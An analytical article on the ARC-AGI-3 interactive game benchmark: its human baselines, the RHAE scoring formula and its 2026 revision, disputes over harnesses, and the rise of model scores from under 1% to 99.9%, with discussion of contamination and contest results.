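It is unclear whether the public or hidden games are harder. According to the paper, the designers made the public games easier for both people and AI. In its testing policy, however, ARC Prize describes the public set as harder than the semi-private one and expects systems to score lower on it. This doesn't refute the claim that the hidden games are unfamiliar, since games can differ in kind without being harder, but it suggests that the designers misjudged how difficult the hidden games would be, at least for AI.

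### The human testers

The paper reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games, about a third of which were included in the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. They were members of the public who came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They could play each game only once, for up to 30 minutes. ARC Prize gave them the same short prompt as the AI models and did not mention AI testing.

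Ten first-time players tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. It excluded sessions in which people rushed through many games looking for easy ones. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes, and the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

The testers earned money for finishing games, not for using few actions. They may therefore have used more actions than they would have with a reward for efficiency, which would make the human baseline easier for an AI system to match.

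### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). Let *a* be the number of actions a system needs to complete a level and *h* the human baseline. To find *h*, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the median. If there are two middle values, it takes the higher, so with either four or five finishers the third-best result counts. The level score is

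s = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. If the system completes the first k of a game's n levels, the game score is

E = min(Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l, Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l·sₗ / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l).

The second expression is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. The first expression caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed, so high efficiency on early levels can't make up for failing later ones. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

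Suppose a game has five levels, as in the paper's own examples, and a system fails the last one:

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Failed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.42 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 4.42 divided by 15, or 29.5%. The system completed 80% of the levels, which carry 66.7% of the total weight. Without squaring, its score would have been 42.7%.

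ARC Prize scores levels separately because their lengths differ. In the public game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If the score used the total number of actions for the whole game, a small inefficiency in level 6 would matter more than everything the player did in level 1. Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game and are harder to complete by luck.

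### The revision of April 2026

At launch, the baseline was the second-best human result on each level, and the level score was capped at 1. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median human result and raised the cap on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

ARC Prize had two reasons. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the best human results. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on all but one level still scored below 100%, because the extra efficiency earned no credit.

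The paper's revised version is inconsistent about the new cap. Its formula, min(1.15, h/a)², caps the ratio before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.3225, but the text gives a maximum of 115%. The current documentation, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, limits a level score to 1.15. The cap therefore applies after squaring, and a system reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

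The difference affects scores near the top. If a system reaches the cap on the first four of five levels, it needs only 0.7 on the last for a game score of 100%, so it can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on that level. Under the printed formula, it could use 68% more. Either way, ARC Prize's statement that 100% means matching the human baseline on every level is not strictly true.

The launch scores changed too. The March figures come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the April figures from the revised paper.

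| | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Second-best result | Median result |
| Highest level score | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The new rules can't have lowered GPT-5.4's score. They use the median finisher as the baseline instead of the second-best, and the median finisher never needs fewer actions, so the same run would score the same or higher. The score must have fallen for another reason, perhaps because ARC Prize ran the model again.

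The models' ranking means little in either month. A model that completes only the tutorial of a six-level game, and does so as efficiently as the baseline, earns 1/21 of that game's score, which adds 0.09 percentage points to its average over 55 games. Opus 4.6's score equals about six such tutorials, and Grok's about one.

The revision also leaves the baseline unchanged for hard levels that only two or three people complete, because the median is then the second-best result, which was already the baseline. In the public game su15, three of 13 players completed levels 5 to 9, which make up 78% of the game's weight. If these players supplied the baseline, most of the game score still depends on a comparison with the second-best result among three unusually successful players.

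### Why thinking is free

RHAE counts only actions that affect the game. A system can reason for hours between two moves, or simulate thousands of possible moves, without lowering its score. ARC Prize defends this choice on the grounds that real-world actions take time and energy and can do damage. It also argues that actions, unlike computing, can be counted the same way for people and machines.

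The choice also fits Chollet's definition of intelligence, which penalises the experience a system needs to learn a skill but not the computation it uses. The number of actions in a game is a rough measure of that experience, but it doesn't include what the system learned before the test, so RHAE measures only part of what his formula requires. RHAE also doesn't measure practical cost, which ARC Prize's leaderboard shows separately.

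### What squaring hides

ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers half marks too generous for a system that needs twice as many actions as a person. Squaring gives such a system a quarter of the marks. This discourages brute force, but systems with very different abilities can get similar scores. A system that completed every level of every game with five times the baseline number of actions would score 4%. If every game had six levels, a system that completed only the tutorials, as efficiently as the baseline, would score 4.8%. The first system would rank lower even though it can evidently work out how every game functions. Publishing the share of levels completed alongside RHAE would distinguish the two.

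To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. Evaluating a model can still cost tens of thousands of dollars. The paper calls the effect on the score negligible because a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4%. This is true of the level itself, but the system also loses the chance to play later levels.

A system might take six times the baseline to work out level 2 of a five-level game, then play the other levels as efficiently as a person. It would score 87% without the limit but 6.7% with it, because only level 1 would then count. A system that is slow to explore but good at applying what it learns could therefore look far worse than it is. How often this happened at launch is unknown.

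### What "humans solve 100%" means

The launch announcement read: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, which the benchmark's design guarantees, as it did for ARC-AGI-2. The AI figure is an average efficiency score, so the two figures are not on the same scale, as The Decoder points out.

In the data that ARC Prize released for the 25 public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. Some of those who failed might have succeeded with more time or patience, since unsuccessful attempts had a median length of only 5.9 minutes and players paid for each game they finished had a reason to abandon hard ones.

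These data also put an upper bound on the average player's score. In ls20, six of 13 players completed all seven levels, two stopped after five, one stopped after two, and the other four completed at most one. Even if they had all matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average game score would have been at most about 56%. The true figure is probably lower, because some finishers are always slower than the median.

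In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result they wanted. The objection to the 100% human score is sound, because the baseline defines human performance as 100% and the paper does not analyse how a typical player scores. momom2 also claims that the score is nearly a yes-or-no measure of whether a system matches the best human, but since April the baseline has been the median finisher, and a system that needs 40% more actions still gets about half marks.

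ARC Prize's main claim, that untrained people can solve every game, is more modest, and the study supports it well. The flawed comparison also does not mean that the gap at launch was small. An average player's score on ls20 may have been well below 56%, but completing the first two of its seven levels at the baseline earns 10.7%, over 20 times the best model's average.

### The launch rule on harnesses

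A harness is the software around a model during a test. For the official leaderboard, ARC Prize did not allow harnesses designed for ARC-AGI-3. Every model received the same short prompt, with an instruction to win the game but no explanation of how to do so. Each model could carry its previous reply over to the next turn. ARC Prize supplied no tools, although a provider's system might use its own tools behind the API.

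The rule was meant to prevent two kinds of overfitting. A harness can contain solutions to particular games, as ARC Prize showed with a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. It can also contain general advice on how to play this type of game, so that part of the score reflects the work of the people who wrote the advice. ARC Prize compares a system taking the official test to a person who walks into the test centre without having heard of ARC-AGI-3. Results with special harnesses go on a separate community leaderboard, where developers report their own scores.

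Some of the evidence for the rule came from researchers at Duke University. Their harness lets a model write Python code to search and process the record of its earlier moves, which would otherwise soon become too long for the model to read. They developed it on ls20, ft09 and vc33, the three public games from the preview, and it solved all three with about as many actions as people needed. ARC Prize then tested it with Opus 4.6 on the other public games, which the researchers had not been able to see. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but the score on bp35 stayed at 0%.

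ARC Prize concludes that the model could perceive the games well enough through the API, since it did so well on tr87. But the harness let the model examine the screen with code, so the result doesn't show that a model without tools can read a grid of 4,096 cells equally well.

The experiment shows that the harness was unreliable, but two games are too few to show the second conclusion, that success with a harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. The Decoder describes tr87 as a game the researchers knew, but it is not one of the three games the paper lists as targets. If they had not seen the variant either, the harness did work on at least one new game. The other game, bp35, is hard for people too. Only two of 14 finished it, compared with six of 12 for tr87, so the two results may partly reflect the difficulty of the games.

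The line between a model and its harness is also hard to draw. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first applied to existing models. Under the launch rule, a method for managing memory would count only if the provider had built it into the API, not if a user had added it. ARC Prize and OpenAI argued over this distinction in July 2026, and ARC Prize now reports results for two kinds of harness.

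## How ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.5% to 99.9%, 2026

In ARC Prize's revised launch results of April 2026, no commercial model scored above 0.5% on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that uses the memory features of OpenAI's own API. These are the main scores that ARC Prize verified on the 55 semi-private games after the launch:

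| Model | Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard, old prompt | 0.43% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard, old prompt | 0.18% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard, new prompt | 1.5% | about $10,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard, new prompt | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | Standard, new prompt | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 |
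| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is equivalent to perfect scores on about four of the 55 games, and Opus 5's 30.2% to perfect scores on 16 or 17. Opus 5 might have scored higher at maximum effort, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a short testing window allowed only one run, at high effort.

The first two scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones, because ARC Prize changed the prompt in June. GPT and Gemini models had often replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1", so they carried no notes into the next turn. The new prompt states explicitly that a model's notes will carry forward. ARC Prize kept the six earlier models' old scores because retesting them would have cost an estimated $40,000, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Part of the difference between GPT-5.5 and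 GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore come from the clearer prompt.

### What the first replays showed

ARC Prize records every game and the reasoning the model returns. For its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, AI coding agents compared 160 replays of public games against written solutions, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model noticed what a key did but didn't work out how to use it to win. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the container and another applied the paint, but it never worked out how to use them together. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game about matching a symbol to an exit, as a version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks.

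Completing a level could leave a model with a wrong idea of the game's rules. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but didn't turn them into a plan. In ar25, it described the mirrored movement correctly and then went on to compare the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize attributed this to the model's difficulty in condensing what it had observed. (GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so this analysis relies on separate runs with a prompt that asked for more explanation.)

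Opus 4.8 found rules faster than Opus 4.7, completing the first level of ar25 in 24 actions rather than 136. In another game, dc22, it completed three levels and then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, going through five theories that contradicted one another.

### What the official harness discarded

Some of this behaviour may have come from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, describes how the official harness treated a model's memory. One turn went roughly like this:

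1. The harness sent the model the current screen as text, along with a record of earlier screens, moves and replies.
2. The model reasoned in private, then replied with an action and perhaps a short note.
3. The harness carried out the action and added the reply to the record. The private reasoning was lost.
4. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

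Suppose a model sees an object rotate and reasons that the object's direction decides which side receives paint. It plans to rotate the object twice more and then press another key. If it replies only "ACTION3", it will see on the next turn that it pressed this key, but not why or what it had planned to do next. It has to work out the plan again, and may arrive at a different one. One would expect a model to wander from theory to theory under these conditions, as GPT-5.5 did, although a model with a full memory could also do so.

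The limit of 175,000 characters also mattered, because a screen has 4,096 cells and the record could hold at most 42 full screens, even at one character per cell. Opus 4.7 spent 136 actions on one level, and by the end most of its early experiments would have disappeared from the record.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol through its Responses API with two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation so that the model can continue a plan. The second, compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it no longer had to interpret the game again before every move. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings.

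These figures come from the 25 public games, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% come from the semi-private ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares 38.3% with 30.2% despite this difference. The public games seem to be easier for models. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and 1.5%. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the two settings fell in the same proportion as its score with the official harness, it would be about 22% on the semi-private games. The odds method for comparing versions of a test gives about 26%. Both estimates are rough, but both are below Opus 5's 30.2%, so they don't support the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken it.

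OpenAI also used the published records of human play to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto says that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI would benefit from a low human score, but its estimate fits the records much better than Alberto's figure, since people finished only 42% of the games they started.

### Chollet's reply and a second harness

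For official scores, Chollet considered a harness unacceptable if someone built it for the benchmark or if it contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. He accepted general API settings if the provider did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this tolerable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

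The Decoder interprets the reply as a concession that the official test put OpenAI at a disadvantage, though it is less clear whether Anthropic was equally disadvantaged. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. If it did, the harness accounts for some of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

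ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and the interface is the same for all companies. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra with both on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

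| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

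The often-quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. The second harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The 99.9% is also the best of six runs that average 98.3%, so some of its lead over the others may be luck.

Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. A model that can't reason in private may write more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness keeps, but this is a guess because ARC Prize doesn't discuss the result. If the no-reasoning setting does turn off private reasoning, the Provider Adapter harness had none to preserve, so the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from how it handled the rest of the conversation.

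More reasoning usually made a run cheaper, presumably because the model needed fewer moves and each move adds text to process. Even so, Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. ARC Prize also puts the cost of the electricity a brain would use at less than a tenth of a cent per game, but an API price also covers hardware, staff and profit.

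### How Astra played

With a score of 99.9%, Astra must have completed every game in that run and lost the remaining tenth of a point by playing some levels slowly. Failing only the last level of a six-level game loses 6/21 of that game's score, which would lower the average over 55 games by about half a point.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes people who failed the level, which makes it stricter than a comparison with all testers, but the testers had no financial reason to use fewer actions.

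Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than a person. This is still true of brute-force programs, but leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people do.

Astra's visible notes use an algebra-like shorthand of its own. In the game s5i5, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Other notes matched each operation to the coordinates of its control, or combined the turn number with the player's position and direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation and written its own equations for reflections. Such notes are particularly useful with the Standard harness, which keeps no other record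 of the model's reasoning.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside harness in which a model can run its own code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against the screen. These runs do not count towards the official score because the human testers had no computer or notepad to help them.

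### Memory, reasoning and practice

The harness made a large difference, but better memory explains only part of the rise. With similar memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra, the newer model, never scored below 96.7% on the semi-private games, which appear to be harder. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Astra led by more than 50 points in both comparisons.

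Outside developers have reported near-perfect scores for weaker models too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says Opus 5 completed every level in a harness that developers also use for ordinary products. If that is right, Opus 5 could already do most of what the games require by July, and the official test did not show it. But outside developers can run only the public games, and they can adjust their software until it works on them. ARC Prize has not verified the Strands Agents result.

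*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists a self-reported score of 99.99% for GPT-5.5 on the public games, with a harness of the Provider Adapter type. This is hard to believe, because OpenAI got only 38.3% from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. Either the harness gave GPT-5.5 much more help or the figure is wrong.

The difference between models is harder to interpret, because better general reasoning and practice on similar games would both raise a model's score. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after ARC-AGI-3 and its format became public. Anthropic has not explained the gain. A company could have built similar games, labelled useful moves and recoveries from mistakes, and used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to encourage exploration and planning. ARC Prize's published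 game engine would have made this easier.

The replays don't settle the question either. They show Opus 5 and Astra keeping track of rules and testing predictions, which looks like reasoning rather than recall, but training on similar games could teach a model these same habits, including the compact notation. It could also make models less likely to mistake new games for Tetris or Breakout, as earlier models tended to, by giving them more suitable games to compare with. The hidden games have different mechanics from the public ones, so what a model learned from such training would still have to transfer to some extent.

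### A second opinion from Witness

An unrelated test of the same ability could help to separate the two. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, which put it in a statistical tie with Claude Fable 5 and the open-weight model Kimi K3. But on ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored about ten points higher than Anthropic's Fable models. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

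In one of Ning's puzzles, built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning concluded that the pattern fits training on data from this genre of game, but Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all, and that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although it was far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by less. He expects interactive games to develop as coding tests did, with training effort going first into the best-known benchmark and later into a wider range of tasks.

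The sizes of the two gains are not directly comparable, because the ARC-AGI-3 score exaggerates improvement in the middle of its range. A system that completes every level but takes three times as many actions as the baseline scores 11%. A later version that takes one and a half times as many scores 44%, and one that matches the baseline scores 100%. The weighting of levels has a similar effect. A system that completes the first three of six levels at the baseline gets 29% of the game's score, and one that completes all six gets 100%.

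A steady improvement in ability could therefore produce a sudden rise on ARC-AGI-3 and a modest one on a test with a less steep scoring scale. The Witness results are a reason to suspect that Opus 5 had some practice with the genre, but they don't show how much that practice contributed to its 30.2% score. There isn't even this much independent evidence about Astra, which scored far higher.

### Small models on a single graphics processor

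The 2026 Kaggle contest also used hidden games, but its ban on internet access excluded Astra and Opus 5. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists $850,000 in prizes, including a $700,000 grand prize for the first program to score 100%. If nobody wins the grand prize, it carries over to the next annual competition. Each program has nine hours on one graphics processor to play all the games.

The Duck, by Tufa Labs, won the first milestone prize, for the best program published by 30 June. It uses Qwen 3.6 27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. The model writes Python to inspect each game's screen and choose its moves. Banwait gives its score on the hidden games as 1.21. The runner-up, Reki, scored 0.87. It showed pictures of the screen to another small model, Gemma-4-31B, which planned up to four actions at a time.

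In November, Banwait, an independent researcher, reported a score of 16.53 for a program called Sarbloh. Before the model chooses a move, ordinary code converts the screen into a list of objects and works out which cells are connected, which areas are closed off and which shapes match. It gives the model these relations as facts. A single screen doesn't show what an object is for, so the program offers only guesses about this, each with a quick test. On 23 games Banwait had not used to build the code, it reconstructed every screen correctly, but its guesses about the objects' roles were right only 6% to 50% of the time.

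Banwait concludes that models fail mainly because they cannot see the games properly. On the first level of ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions and failed when it received the screen as rows of numbers. Given a picture instead, it needed 12 to 24 actions, and when it also had a description of the scene and could run code, it needed six. This was a single trial on one level. OpenAI's experiment tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score while still presenting the screens as text, so perception can't be the only obstacle, at least for larger models.

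By contrast, Tufa Labs found that hand-built tools hurt its model and that most of its gains came from using images and better base models, according to ARC Prize. Sarbloh uses a newer Qwen model than The Duck, so the improvement from 1.21 to 16.53 doesn't isolate the effect of Banwait's code.

### Why the contest scores are so much lower

Secrecy can't explain the gap between Sarbloh's 16.53 and Astra's 99.9%, because ARC Prize hid the games in both cases. The rules on harnesses can't either, since Kaggle entrants may write any software, including aids that the official leaderboard for commercial models prohibits.

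That leaves the models and the hardware. A program that must run on a single processor with 96 gigabytes of memory can use only a fairly small model, and nine hours for 55 games would allow less than ten minutes per game. The 2025 contest's figures imply a rate of roughly $1 per processor-hour, so the whole run would cost about $10. Even if the rate were double that, Astra's best run would have cost about a thousand times as much. The limits on models and hardware are hard to separate because a larger model would also need more hardware.

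A harness can't make up for a weak model under these conditions. Banwait first adapted Prime Agent, an open harness. He lists its self-reported score on the public games as 95.5% with Opus 5. With a small model and the contest's limits, his version scored at most 0.27 on the hidden games. It restarted levels more than 350 times without completing any.

Sarbloh scored 63.5% in one pass through the public games on the same type of processor, almost four times its score on the hidden games. Some of this gap probably arose because Banwait could study the public games while developing the program, and some because the public games seem to be easier. Sarbloh also had about twice as long for each public game, if the hidden run had 55 games. Another entrant also found that results on the public games did not predict results on the contest's leaderboard well.

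A commercial run is less secret than a Kaggle run because the semi-private games pass through the provider's API. Each of Astra's 12 official runs sent these games to OpenAI. ARC Prize could check for a leak by testing Astra on the 55 private games, but only if OpenAI let the model run on computers outside the company's control.

Entries for the contest closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize scheduled the final results for 4 December 2026. Sarbloh's score predates the final ranking.

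### After ARC-AGI-3

Around the launch, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. His claim was weaker than the headline. ARC Prize had also said that a saturated test would not prove that AGI existed, and in September it called Astra's results meaningful progress but not AGI. It still expects a future AGI to solve the games with the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

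ARC-AGI-3 no longer separates the best models when they use their providers' memory features, because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement. ARC Prize says that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. For the next generation of tests, it is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. It gave no format or release date in September. Such a test would be harder to mark than grid puzzles, which have one right answer, or games, which show when a level is complete, because an invention has no answer key and people may disagree about its value.
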